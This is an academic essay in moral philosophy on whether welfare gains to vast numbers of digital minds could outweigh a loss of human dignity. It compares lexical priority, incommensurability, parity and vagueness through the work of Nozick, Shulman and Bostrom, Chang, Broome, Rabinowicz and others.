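# Incommensurability and lexical priority of dignity over welfare

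## The question: can a large enough welfare gain justify a loss of dignity?

Human dignity, as most philosophers now use the term, is an unearned standing that every person has, and it stays the same however well or badly the person's life is going. Many people believe that this standing limits what anyone may do to a person for the sake of a greater good. That belief is easy to hold when the good is modest but harder when the good can grow without limit, as it might one day with digital minds, meaning computer systems with experiences or desires of their own.

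Philosophers have proposed several views on which such gains would not outweigh a loss of dignity. The loss and the gain might be incommensurable, meaning that making the trade and refusing it are not equally good, but neither is better. Or dignity might have lexical priority over welfare, so that any amount of dignity outranks every amount of welfare, just as any word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B in a dictionary. The choice between these views matters a good deal when the gain is enormous, because lexical priority forbids the trade, while incommensurability merely does not require it.

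### Dignity and welfare

Dignity here means a person's standing as someone whom others may not treat as replaceable or exchangeable. The idea goes back at least to Kant, who held in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* that whatever has a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while what has dignity is above all price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* entry lists several possible sources of this standing, including the capacity for rational choice, membership of the human species, sentience and creation in the image of God. The choice of source hardly affects what dignity rules out, but it does affect who has dignity, since a digital mind could have the capacity for rational choice but could not be a member of the human species.

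Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Hedonists think this depends on pleasure and pain, others on getting what one wants, and still others on a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. The problem arises on all of these theories.

Robert Nozick gives an example of an act that may violate dignity without reducing welfare. In *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he asks whether it would be all right to kill someone painlessly and immediately create another person who will be just as happy for as long as the victim would have been. Total welfare would not fall, and its distribution would not change. If the killing is still wrong, the reason cannot be a fall in welfare. A natural explanation is that the killer treated a person as replaceable.

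### From the utility monster to digital minds

The same excerpt contains Nozick's better-known objection to utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximize total welfare. He imagined "utility monsters", beings who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than the victims lose. Utilitarianism seems to require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw", which Nozick thought unacceptable. He also noted that humans may be utility monsters to animals, if people always gain more from eating an animal than the animal loses.

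How much Nozick's example proves is debatable. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Richard Yetter Chappell describes a monster that starts out in massive suffering, and suggests that many readers will want to help it even at great cost to others. Part of the resistance to Nozick's monster may therefore be resistance to giving more to someone who is already well off. Even so, the best test of dignity uses the kind of gain Nozick describes, additional happiness for beings who are not in distress, because a defender of dignity who cannot reject that trade has little hope of rejecting one that relieves agony.

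For decades, Nozick's utility monster was only a thought experiment used to challenge utilitarianism. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argued that engineers might actually build one. They call it a "super-beneficiary", a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own welfare, and distinguish it from a "super-patient", whose moral status is higher than a human's. They describe nine routes to very high digital welfare, three of which matter most here.

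Copying digital minds is the simplest way to produce a very large welfare gain. Anyone with the hardware can duplicate software exactly and almost at once, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a lifetime as the human population does in several centuries. Running the minds faster is another way. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that a humanlike digital mind could think thousands of times faster than a person, perhaps millions. Such a mind would experience thousands of years in one calendar year.

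The remaining route, hedonic range, is more speculative. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating has nearly as much at stake per second. There was therefore selection pressure for the worst pains to be more intense than the best pleasures. An engineer would be under no such pressure and could perhaps build minds whose pleasures are at least as intense as the worst pains.

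The philosopher David Mathers doubts that last step. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, he points out that it is hard to say what makes one individual's pleasure more intense than another's, and he leans towards the view that every conscious mind has the same maximum intensity. If he is right, no digital mind could feel more pleasure at any one moment than a human can. Digital minds could still live faster, though, and there could be a great many of them.

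### One huge claim or very many small ones

Mathers's strongest criticism is that Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual, yet the first route they list is that digital minds could be copied in very large numbers. Being numerous does not make any single mind better at turning resources into welfare, nor does it show that digital minds as a group are more efficient than humans as a group. It shows only that the group's total welfare could be very large. Mathers allows that the slip may just be a subsection in the wrong place.

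Whether a welfare gain goes to one being or is spread across many matters for the ethics of dignity. If one being stands to gain ten thousand happy years and a human stands to lose forty, the being has the larger claim even when the two are compared alone. If ten thousand minds each stand to gain one happy year, no single mind has a claim nearly as strong as the human's, and the minds' claims outweigh it only if their gains are added together. Someone who rejects adding gains across lives can therefore side with the human against the many minds, but so far has no answer to the single being's claim.

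Recent forecasts suggest that a large welfare gain would more likely come, at least at first, from many digital minds than from a few with enormous capacities for welfare. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, expects that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. He counts systems by observable traits such as stable goals and general intelligence, and leaves open whether they have any welfare. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts, whose median answer was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. Asked what share of digital welfare would belong, after ten years, to minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity, the experts gave a median answer of 7.5%, and the most common answer was zero. The sample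 probably leans towards people who take digital minds seriously, so the respondents' doubts about such large minds carry some weight.

Others reject the premise. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that current artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture. If no computer system ever has welfare, nobody will face this trade-off. The philosophical question would remain, because a theory of dignity should have implications for the case even if it never arises.

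### A thousand people and 120,000 years

An example from Shulman and Bostrom makes the structures easier to compare. They suppose that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, one person's energy for a year would sustain 120 digital minds for a year, and the energy of 1,000 people would sustain 120,000. The rate is only an illustration. Mathers reasonably complains that Shulman and Bostrom give hardly any evidence that digital minds will need fewer resources to stay alive than humans, but a different rate would change the arithmetic without changing the problem.

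Let *w* be the welfare in one mind-year, on a scale where an ordinary good year of human life counts as 1. In the example, *w* can be as high as one likes. The example can also take either of the forms that Mathers distinguishes: 120,000 minds with a year each or, if the resources a mind requires grow no faster than its speed, a single mind running 120,000 times as fast as a human.

Two stipulations isolate the conflict between dignity and welfare. The digital minds already exist, so the view that there is no moral reason to create happy beings does not apply. They also have other energy to live on, so a refusal would deprive them of additional good years but would not destroy any of them. If it did destroy digital minds, their own dignity might be at stake, and then the choice would no longer be between dignity and welfare.

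An official who controls the energy supply can now make the transfer in one of three ways.

- The official kills the thousand people and diverts the energy they would have used.
- The official lays a hand on nobody but cuts off the energy the people need in order to live, and they die.
- The people use twice what they need. The official takes the surplus half, and they lose comforts such as travel and warm houses.

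The gain is 120,000 mind-years in each case. Killing is the clearest violation of dignity, because the official treats a thousand people as exchangeable for something better. Losing comforts is, on most views, only a loss of welfare. This case serves as a control, because a structure that protects the people's holidays as firmly as their lives is flawed.

Cutting off subsistence is the hard case, and the one that ordinary policy could bring about. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a basic income that the state owes equally to humans and to a fast-growing population of digital minds. The equal payment falls until it no longer keeps a human alive. If the state instead pays for equal benefits, it buys a year of life for a digital mind with money that would buy a human a day. Mathers replies that fairness does not require equal payments. Many states give disabled people extra benefits, which few people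 call unjust, and humans could also have a claim to larger payments based on need. His reply works while there is enough for everyone, but it does not settle who should get the energy when there is too little, as in the example.

### Required, optional or forbidden

A moral theory can imply that such a trade is required (refusing it would be wrong), forbidden (making it would be wrong) or optional (the official may do either).

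Simple utilitarianism requires all three versions once *w* is high enough. Shulman and Bostrom state the general result that, assuming everyone complies, humans ought to hand all resources to existing super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful to them. They instead favour a compromise that keeps a small share for humans. They add that deontological theories, on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, often treat giving away one's own possessions as admirable but optional, and redistributing other people's as forbidden. So the verdict can depend on whose comforts are given up and who gives them up.

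People who say that dignity "blocks" a welfare gain often leave it unclear whether they mean that the trade is forbidden or only that it is not required. The weaker claim answers Nozick's complaint, since no one would have to feed the monster. But it leaves the trade optional, so an official who kills the thousand people does nothing wrong. Someone who appeals to dignity on behalf of the thousand presumably wants the killing to be forbidden, and showing that it is not required does not establish that. The difference is easy to miss because "the gain does not justify the loss" can mean either.

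### Why an ordinary sum gives way

The argument that a large enough welfare gain can justify a loss of dignity relies on a feature of ordinary numbers. Enough copies of any positive amount, however small, add up to more than any other amount, however large. Enough millimetres laid end to end, for example, will reach the moon. In symbols, for every positive *a* and every *b* there is a whole number *n* such that *n* × *a* > *b*. A scale of value with this feature is called Archimedean.

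Suppose the thousand people have forty good years left on average. Killing them causes a human loss of 40,000, on the scale where a good year counts as 1, and a gain of 120,000 × *w*. The gain exceeds the loss when *w* is above one third, so killing them can increase total welfare even if the digital minds are less happy than humans.

An obvious response is to give human losses more weight. If every unit of human loss counts a million times over, the critical value of *w* rises to about 333,000. That is a strangely large amount of welfare for one year, but the example allows *w* to exceed it. Any finite weight gives a finite critical value, which *w* can also exceed.

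Putting a ceiling on welfare does not help either. If *w* can never exceed one tenth, a year's energy yields only 12,000, which is less than the human loss. But the dead will also not need their energy in later years. Four years of it runs 480,000 mind-years, worth 48,000, which exceeds the human loss, so the calculation again favours the killing. The gain grows by the addition of small amounts, so by the Archimedean property it eventually exceeds any finite loss.

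The argument assumes that the human loss has a finite size on the same scale as the gain, and that the gain can grow without limit. It also assumes a moral premise, that the official ought to choose the option with the larger total. Anyone who wants to forbid the killing at every value of *w* has to reject at least one of these assumptions.

The philosopher Frank Hong argues against the replacement of humanity without appealing to any value besides welfare. He calls his view group prioritarianism. Ordinary prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Hong extends this to groups, so a unit of welfare adds less value the more welfare its group already has. On his view, the value of the world is *g*(*H*) + *g*(*D*), where *H* is the total welfare of humans, *D* is that of digital minds, and *g* is a function that rises ever more slowly. If *g* is the square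 root and digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient as humans at turning resources into welfare, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of all resources. If *g* is the logarithm, humans get half, however efficient digital minds become.

That defends humanity as a group, but it does little for the thousand people. If all eight billion humans are equally happy, the thousand account for one part in eight million of human welfare. On the logarithmic version, a slightly larger proportional rise in the welfare of digital minds outweighs the thousand deaths, and a high enough *w* produces that rise. Hong could protect the thousand by counting them as a separate group, but if every individual may count as a group, the view becomes ordinary prioritarianism again, and the summed gains to the many digital minds again outweigh the deaths.

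## Neither better, worse nor equal: incomparability, parity and vagueness

The calculation that favoured killing the thousand people compared their loss with the digital minds' gain on a single scale. The natural objection, that dignity and welfare have no common measure, can mean two things. On the weaker meaning, killing the thousand may still be the better option.

### No unit and no ranking

The idea of incommensurability began in geometry, when the Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers gives the length of a square's diagonal relative to its side. The two lengths can still be compared, since the diagonal is clearly longer. As the philosopher Ruth Chang notes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), both can also be measured on the scale of the real numbers.

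The claim that two goods have no common measure can mean that they share no cardinal scale, which would show how much better one is than the other. It can also mean that they cannot be ranked at all. The first meaning does not imply the second, since a person can be sure that porridge is a better breakfast than cereal without knowing by how much.

Suppose no unit can express both a thousand deaths and 120,000 happy years. Then the critical value of one third for *w*, the welfare in one mind-year, is meaningless. The killing could still be better than refusing when *w* is a million, or refusing could be better whatever *w* is. Chang reads Kant's contrast between dignity and price as the claim that only things with a price have a cardinal measure. If Kant meant no more than that, his contrast rules out calculating a critical value for *w*, but it does not rule out the killing.

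The literature uses "incommensurable" for both ideas and several others. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher whose 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom* shaped the modern debate, treats "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms. Chang keeps "incommensurable" for the lack of a cardinal unit. James Griffin, whose book *Well-Being* also appeared in 1986, uses the word in five senses, which Andersson and Herlitz list in *Value Incommensurability* (2022). One of the five is trumping, his name for lexical priority, which definitely ranks one value above another.

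From here on, two options are again "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equally good, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. They are "incomparable" when no positive value relation holds between them. A positive relation, such as "at least as good as", describes how two options compare, while a negative one, such as "not worse than", only rules out a way they might compare. If "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only basic positive relations, all incommensurable options are incomparable. Much of the debate is about whether there are other basic positive relations.

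### Better in what respect?

One stick can be greater than another only in some respect, such as length or weight. Chang thinks that value comparisons work the same way, and she calls the respect in which two things are compared the covering consideration. Two careers might be incomparable as sources of happiness even though one is better paid.

Chang argues that even the seemingly obvious claim that a human life is more valuable than a good dinner needs a covering consideration. Suppose an emergency-room doctor could save lives for 20 hours a day, but works for 16 and spends some of the remaining time on fine meals. Few people would accuse the doctor of misjudging what a life is worth. Arranging a whole life means balancing several goods, and in that respect the dinner is sometimes the better choice.

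The official's options also rank differently in different respects. Killing the thousand is better with respect to total welfare once *w* is high enough, but refusing is better at every *w* with respect to treating persons as irreplaceable. These comparisons are easy, but they don't settle what to do. The dispute is over how the options compare when everything relevant is taken into account. Chang allows a covering consideration to be just a list of the things that matter, so "overall" need not name a further value that has dignity and welfare as components.

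A comparison can also fail because the covering consideration does not apply. The number four is neither tastier nor less tasty than a dream, and Chang calls such pairs noncomparable. The covering consideration does apply to the official's two courses of action, because it makes sense to ask how much reason there is to take each. This is so even if dignity and welfare are themselves noncomparable, as someone might argue because dignity is a standing that people have and welfare is an amount of something. If the comparison between the two actions fails, it fails for some other reason.

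### The Small Improvement Argument

Raz imagines a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but an argument that Chang named the Small Improvement Argument gives us reason to doubt that they are equally good. It has three premises.

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
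3. The legal career with the higher salary is still not better than the musical career.

If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. But the higher salary improves the legal career (second premise) without making it better than the other career (third premise). So the original careers are not equally good, and since neither is better, they are incommensurable.

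The same argument applies to the official who can cut off the energy that the thousand need in order to live.

1. At some value of *w*, neither cutting off the energy nor leaving it on is better.
2. Cutting it off is slightly better if one digital mind also gets an extra happy hour.
3. The extra hour does not make cutting it off better than leaving it on.

The third premise is hard to reject for anyone who accepts the first. The utilitarian sum gives an exact tie when *w* is one third, and one more happy hour for one digital mind would then make it better for a thousand people to die. Someone can believe that the gain and the loss are closely matched without believing that a single hour could determine which is greater.

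The first premise is more contentious. A utilitarian who accepts it will say that the options are exactly equal at that point and will reject the third premise. Someone who thinks that any loss of dignity outranks any gain in welfare will reject the first premise, because they think leaving the energy on is always better. The argument therefore has force for people who hold neither view and think that at some point the choice stops being clear. It also concerns only small improvements, so it leaves open whether a much larger gain would make the improved option better.

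A simpler explanation of why the extra salary or the extra hour seems not to settle the matter may be that one option is better, or the two are exactly equal, and we cannot tell which. Chang (2002) argues against this explanation in *The Possibility of Parity*. Someone may judge that a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse to them than a cup of jasmine tea, and that a slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would not taste better than the coffee either. It is hard to see what fact about their own taste they are missing. Or a philosophy department may compare two candidates' published work in exhaustive detail and conclude that neither has shown more talent. The committee members then have positive evidence for their conclusion, rather than no evidence either way.

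The remaining reply doesn't rely on examples. Suppose that one career would be better than a very different one if it paid enough more, and worse if it paid enough less. Suppose also that a single dollar can never take it from worse to better. Then at some salary in between, the first career is neither better nor worse than the second. If the two were equally good at that salary, fifty cents more would make the first better and fifty cents less would make it worse. Those two salaries are only a dollar apart, which contradicts the second supposition. So the careers are not equally good at that salary.

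The coffee example helps little with a thousand deaths, because people don't have the same authority over that question as over their own taste. The abstract version applies better, but it assumes that enough hours of digital happiness would make it better to cut off the energy, which a strict defender of dignity denies. Chang grants that some goods may be so different that no series of small improvements to one would make it better than the other, though she thinks such cases are hard to find.

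### Rough equality and parity

Raz concluded that the two careers are incomparable. That follows only if "better", "worse" and "equally good" exhaust the ways two things can compare, an assumption Chang calls the Trichotomy Thesis. Griffin and Derek Parfit offered an alternative in the 1980s. Parfit imagines a novelist and two poets competing for a literary prize. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First. Neither the First Poet nor the Novelist is worse than the other, yet the Second Poet need not be better than the Novelist. Parfit explains this by taking the First Poet and the Novelist to be only roughly equal.

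Two options are "roughly equal" here when neither is worse and something can be better than one of them without being better than the other. The difference between them can still be large, and the choice can still matter. Parfit held that this imprecision belongs to the values themselves and would remain even if we knew all the facts and had perfectly exact concepts. In his view, two ordeals that differ greatly in length and intensity have no precise ranking because no scale fixes how much intensity matters compared with length. Griffin's position is harder to classify, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists him among those who explain incommensurability by vagueness.

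On Chang's reading, Parfit keeps the three familiar relations and lets each be either precise or rough. Chang goes further and adds a fourth relation, parity, which has nothing to do with imprecision. To show that this is more than a new use of the word "comparable", she imagines people who recognize only "better" and "worse", and who therefore call any two equally good things incomparable. They would be making a substantive mistake, because they would be overlooking a way in which things can compare. Perhaps people who recognize only three relations are making the same mistake.

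Chang's main argument that some incommensurable things are nevertheless comparable is the Chaining Argument. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and suppose they are not equally creative either. Now imagine a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in one respect of creativity, and ends with Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang then relies on the principle that, where two things are very different in kind, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. It follows, one step at a time from Talentlessi back up the line, that every sculptor is comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo. Since none of the three familiar relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, some fourth relation must.

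The argument is awkward for anyone who thinks that dignity and welfare are incomparable. Suppose that cutting off the thousand people's energy would give one digital mind one extra happy minute. That is obviously worse than leaving the energy on, so the two options are comparable. Now suppose we add happy minutes one at a time. A believer in incomparability could deny that cutting off the energy is worse even when the gain is one minute, but that is very hard to believe. Otherwise, they have to say that at some point a single added minute makes the options incomparable.

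The first answer may be less bad than it sounds. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the Chaining Argument is a sorites, like the argument that nobody is bald because losing one hair never makes anyone bald. If "is comparable with" is vague, as "bald" is, each small step looks harmless even though comparability fails somewhere along the way. If it is precise, Elson argues, the Chaining Argument either begs the question or has no force against an opponent. Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, makes a related objection. Assuming that small changes in one respect never produce incomparability almost rules out incomparability from the start, so the principle comes close to assuming what Chang wants to prove.

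In her chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's volume, Chang answers that her principle applies only to certain pairs, which she tries to specify. She also says that "comparable" can be vague only if "better", "worse", "equally good" or "on a par" is vague too. This helps her only if all four are precise in the cases at issue, and there is little reason to think they are. The Chaining Argument makes it harder to defend the claim that dignity and welfare are incomparable, but it does not prove that they are on a par.

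It is also unclear what parity is. Chang has compared the difference between two things on a par to a distance without a direction, such as the 345 air miles between London and Glasgow. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, objects that distance is a poor analogy for value, because one thing can have more goodness than another but Glasgow does not have more distance than London.

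Carlson's own definition of parity uses only the relation "better than". An option *a* is "almost better" than *b* if *a* is not better than *b*, but either everything better than *a* is also better than *b*, or everything worse than *b* is also worse than *a*. Two options are on a par if neither is better and some third option is better than one of them and almost better than the other. (It is also enough if one of them is better than some third option and the other is almost better than it.) The definition explains why parity, unlike equality, is not transitive. Leaving the energy on can be on a par both with cutting it off and with cutting it off and adding an hour, even though the extra hour is an improvement. Carlson's case for the definition also assumes that options on a par are somewhat alike in value, so that anything much better than one is better than the other. This assumption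 becomes important as the gain grows.

Chang's *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (2005) contains a mathematical proof that parity cannot be modelled as an overlap between ranges of value, with one option better than another only when its whole range lies higher. The problem arises once small improvements are possible on both sides. Let *T* be the transfer of energy and *R* the refusal. Let *T*+ be *T* with one extra happy hour for a digital mind, and *R*+ be *R* with one extra happy hour for a human. Suppose that *T*+ is not better than *R*. Then the top of *R*'s range is at least as high as the bottom of *T*+'s, which is above the whole of *T*'s. Since *R*+ lies wholly above *R*, it also lies wholly above *T*, so *R*+ is better than *T*. The model therefore implies that either *T*+ is better than *R* or *R*+ is better than *T*, and it is wrong if neither extra hour should make that difference.

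### Is "better" merely vague?

In his chapter of the volume by Andersson and Herlitz, John Broome argues that whenever neither of two options is definitely better and they are not definitely equal, vagueness is the whole explanation. He thinks "better" is vague in the way "bald" is, so these cases no more require a new relation between options than the existence of men who are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald requires a new relation between people and baldness.

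He uses a standard theory of vagueness called supervaluation. A vague word can be made exact in various acceptable ways, called sharpenings, and a statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them. On one sharpening of "better", it might be better to cut off the thousand people's energy once *w* exceeds 5, and on another only once *w* exceeds 500. When *w* is 50, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that cutting it off is better. An extra happy hour will hardly ever change that, which explains why the third premise of the Small Improvement Argument is so attractive.

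This reading protects dignity less than it seems to. If every sharpening has some critical value of *w*, then it is definitely true that some finite amount of digital happiness would make it better to let the thousand die, although the exact amount is unsettled. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of dignity would have to show that no amount is enough on at least one acceptable sharpening.

Vagueness may not be the whole explanation. There could be a band of values of *w* at which cutting off the energy is definitely neither better nor worse than leaving it on, nor equally good, with vague edges above and below. Broome originally excluded such a band with what he called the collapsing principle. At the upper edge, it would be borderline whether cutting off the energy is better, while leaving it on would definitely not be better. Cutting it off would then have some claim to be better and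 leaving it on would have none, which according to the principle makes cutting it off definitely better. But then the case is not borderline, so the band cannot have a vague edge. Since "better" surely is vague, Broome concluded that there is no band.

Luke Elson found a counterexample to the collapsing principle. He imagines that he likes to holiday in large countries but does not otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, while France might count as better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better. But on any sharpening that makes France not large, the two countries are equally good, so France is not definitely better. Broome now accepts that this shows the principle is not true in general. He adds that Elson's preference is contrived, that the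 principle may still hold in ordinary cases, and that the counterexample contains no band of the disputed kind. Elson agrees with Broome that incommensurability is vagueness.

Broome now relies more on the observation that incommensurability seems to come in degrees. As *w* rises from 10 to 400, cutting off the energy seems to get closer to being better than leaving it on. Vagueness explains this, because more sharpenings count cutting it off as better as *w* rises. If there is instead a band where cutting it off is definitely not better, nothing obvious corresponds to getting closer. Broome admits that this is not conclusive, since some other theory might explain the degrees.

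In her reply in the same volume, Chang argues that we can settle a vague question by stipulating an answer. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can stipulate that he is, and there is nothing left to ask. But if someone torn between investment banking and interior design stipulates that banking is the better career, the question of how the two careers compare is as open as before. Chang calls what is left over "resolutional remainder", and she thinks that vagueness cannot explain it.

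Some of Chang's critics answer that the question seems to remain open after a stipulation only because people are anxious about an important decision. Chang replies with the example of a teacher who has to judge which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. Little depends on the judgment, but declaring one painting the winner does not settle which is more beautiful. Others suggest that questions about value always stay open after a stipulation, even when they are vague. Chang replies that vagueness would then not explain why these cases are hard.

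Her reply is strong against anyone who thinks the official faces only a question of usage. An official who decrees that "better" applies from *w* = 50 upwards has not found out whether a thousand people should lose their energy. It is less clear that the reply defeats Broome, because a decree can leave a moral question open even where a vague word is part of the difficulty. "Person" may well be vague when applied to a developing embryo, and no decree about the word would settle what anyone may do to the embryo.

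### The case for full comparability

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, reject both incomparability and parity, using an argument about comparative expressions in general rather than value in particular. They think that these expressions obey a general logic. If someone invents the word "glof" and says that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, we can infer that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means. They argue that the same logic includes Comparability, the principle that if two things can be assessed for some quality, one has at least as much of it as the other.

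Dorr and colleagues say that apparent exceptions to comparability usually involve a change of meaning. A seminar is neither longer nor shorter than Fifth Avenue, nor equally long, because "long" means one thing for seminars and another for streets. Many philosophers think that qualities with several dimensions are real exceptions. On their view, if one person is quicker-witted and another is better at solving problems, there may be no fact about which is cleverer. Dorr and colleagues think there is such a fact, though it may be vague or unknown.

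Some of their arguments use a principle they call Strong Monotonicity: if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. This principle conflicts with the Small Improvement Argument. Suppose the standard for a good career falls between the original legal career and the slightly better-paid one, so that only the better-paid one is good. If the musical career is good, it is better than the original legal career, which contradicts the argument's first premise. If it is not good, the better-paid legal career is better than it, which contradicts the third.

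Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, dispute the arguments that rest on this principle. Someone who believes in incomparability can accept a weaker principle, that something that is not good is never at least as good as something that is. But concluding that the good thing is better requires assuming that the two are comparable. Dorr and colleagues find the stronger principle obvious in its own right, but their opponents have little reason to agree. In a companion paper, *Consequences of Comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl draw further controversial conclusions from Comparability, and concede that people who reject those conclusions may treat them as arguments against Comparability.

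Comparability would not by itself imply that welfare can outweigh dignity. A ranking on which leaving the energy on is better at every value of *w* satisfies the principle. It excludes the middle position, on which the gain and the loss have no ordinary ranking. A defender of dignity who accepted Comparability would have to say outright that refusing is better.

### Parity as permissible disagreement

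Wlodek Rabinowicz explains parity by starting from the idea that to be good is to be a fitting object of favour. On his account, one option is better than another if rationality requires everyone to prefer it, and two options are equally good if rationality requires everyone to be indifferent. They are on a par if a person may rationally prefer either one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rabinowicz defines Parfit's imprecise equality in the same way.

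Each permissible set of preferences can be seen as one reasonable way of weighing dignity against welfare. Suppose one person may reasonably prefer cutting off the thousand people's energy once *w* exceeds 5, and another only once it exceeds 500. When *w* is 50 they disagree and neither is making a mistake, so the options are on a par. As in the Small Improvement Argument, both prefer the transfer with an extra happy hour to the transfer without it, but the hour does not end their disagreement.

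Rabinowicz's account is structured like Broome's, with permissible preferences in place of sharpenings. But on Broome's account it is unsettled whether cutting off the energy is better when *w* is 50, whereas on Rabinowicz's it is definitely not better, because reason does not require anyone to prefer it. Whether this remains true as *w* rises depends on whether a person may reasonably refuse to prefer the transfer however high *w* is. Even if it is permissible to prefer the transfer, it may not be permissible to carry it out.

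In Rabinowicz's account, a person comparing two options can prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have no settled attitude between them. Any combination of these four attitudes might be permissible, as long as at least one is, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations. Two options are incomparable when having no settled attitude is the only permissible response. Rabinowicz presents these relations as logical possibilities and accepts that other considerations may rule some out.

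Johan Gustafsson objects that Chang's argument for a fourth value relation would work equally well for preferences, so anyone persuaded by it should also accept a fourth kind of preference. Dorr and colleagues raise a more technical problem for Rabinowicz's analysis, on which A is at least as good as B if reason requires people either to prefer A or to be indifferent. Reason might require one or the other of these attitudes without requiring either in particular. A would then be at least as good as B, and B would not be at least as good as A, yet A would not be better than B. Most people would regard that result as a contradiction, but Rabinowicz seems willing to accept it.

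Broome argues that permissible preferences must not run in a circle, and that Rabinowicz cannot explain this by saying that betterness never does, because he defines betterness in terms of preferences. These problems are serious for a theory of what value is, but less serious if the account is used only to work out what parity implies for a particular trade.

The table gives a test for each relation, where two options are compared in a stated respect.

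| Relation | Test |
|---|---|
| Equally good | Any improvement to one option, however small, makes it better than the other. |
| Incommensurable | Neither option is better, and some small improvement to one of them fails to make it better than the other. |
| Incomparable | The options are incommensurable, and no other positive relation holds between them. |
| Roughly equal | Neither option is worse, and the values themselves are too imprecise for exact equality (Griffin, Parfit). |
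| On a par | The options are incommensurable but comparable (Chang), or a person may rationally prefer either (Rabinowicz). |
| Vaguely related | Acceptable ways of making "better" exact give different rankings (Broome). |
| Noncomparable | The respect does not apply to the options, as tastiness does not apply to numbers. |

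## Why parity and rough equality give way when the gain keeps growing

If killing the thousand people is on a par with refusing to, adding one happy hour for a digital mind does not make killing them better than refusing. Adding a billion happy years might, and the gain in the official's example can grow by that much, so its size may still matter.

### A range of reasonable weights

Suppose reasonable people disagree about how much a certain loss of dignity matters. The loss is as bad as losing 100 units of welfare on the lowest reasonable weight, and 10,000 on the highest. On Rabinowicz's account of parity, accepting a trade is better than refusing it if the gain exceeds the loss on every reasonable weight, worse if the gain is smaller than the loss on every reasonable weight, and on a par with refusing if the gain is larger on some and smaller on others.

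A gain of 5,000 exceeds the loss for someone who weights the loss at 4,000 but not for someone who weights it at 6,000, so accepting and refusing the trade are on a par. A gain of 5,001 is better than 5,000 on every weight, but these two people still disagree about the trade, so accepting is still on a par with refusing. This is the pattern in the Small Improvement Argument. A gain of 10,001, however, exceeds the loss on every reasonable weight. Accepting is then better, and if the official must choose the better option, the trade is required.

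The same thing happens with the thousand people. Suppose the violation of dignity in each killing counts for between 100 and 10,000 good years, on top of the forty years of life that each victim loses. The total loss is then between 140,000 and 10,040,000, and the gain is 120,000 × *w*. Killing the thousand is worse than refusing when *w* is below about 1.2, on a par with it when *w* is between about 1.2 and 84, and better when *w* is above 84. Doubling the highest reasonable weight only raises the upper threshold from about 84 to about 167.

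Chang understands parity differently, and *Parity, interval value, and choice* rejects a similar model, in which two options are on a par when the range of values for one lies inside the range for the other. In Chang's counterexample, apple, orange and pineapple juice might be on a par in taste, and a mixture of any two might be better than either alone without being better than the third. Under the model, this cannot hold for all three pairs, because anything better than the juices with the widest and narrowest ranges is also better than the one in the middle. The objection needs three different goods, so a range of weights is still good enough to illustrate a comparison between only dignity and welfare.

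### Notable gains and nominal losses

In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion* (2022), Chang grants that if two careers are on a par, one can become better if its salary rises enough. She expects most believers in incomparability to say something similar. They may think that a mediocre musician and a mediocre physicist are incomparable in creativity, but that if the physicist improves enough to become Einstein, the physicist is more creative than the musician. The economist Mozaffar Qizilbash goes further. He holds that a large enough improvement to one of two options on a par always makes it better, and he treats this as the mark of parity. If he is right, parity can never protect dignity from a gain that grows without limit. Chang replies that a large enough improvement often makes one option better but need not.

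The comparison with Einstein sets a notable instance of one kind of excellence against a nominal instance of another. Parfit (2016) takes a similar case from Chang in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*. Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists, and Einstein was a greater genius than many bad composers. Scientists and composers are therefore sometimes comparable, even if it makes no sense to ask whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius.

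Dignity and welfare seem to be like this too. If an official could give a million digital minds a happy century each by addressing a citizen once by number instead of by name, few people would think the slight outweighed the gain. And killing someone to give a digital mind one happy minute is clearly worse than refusing.

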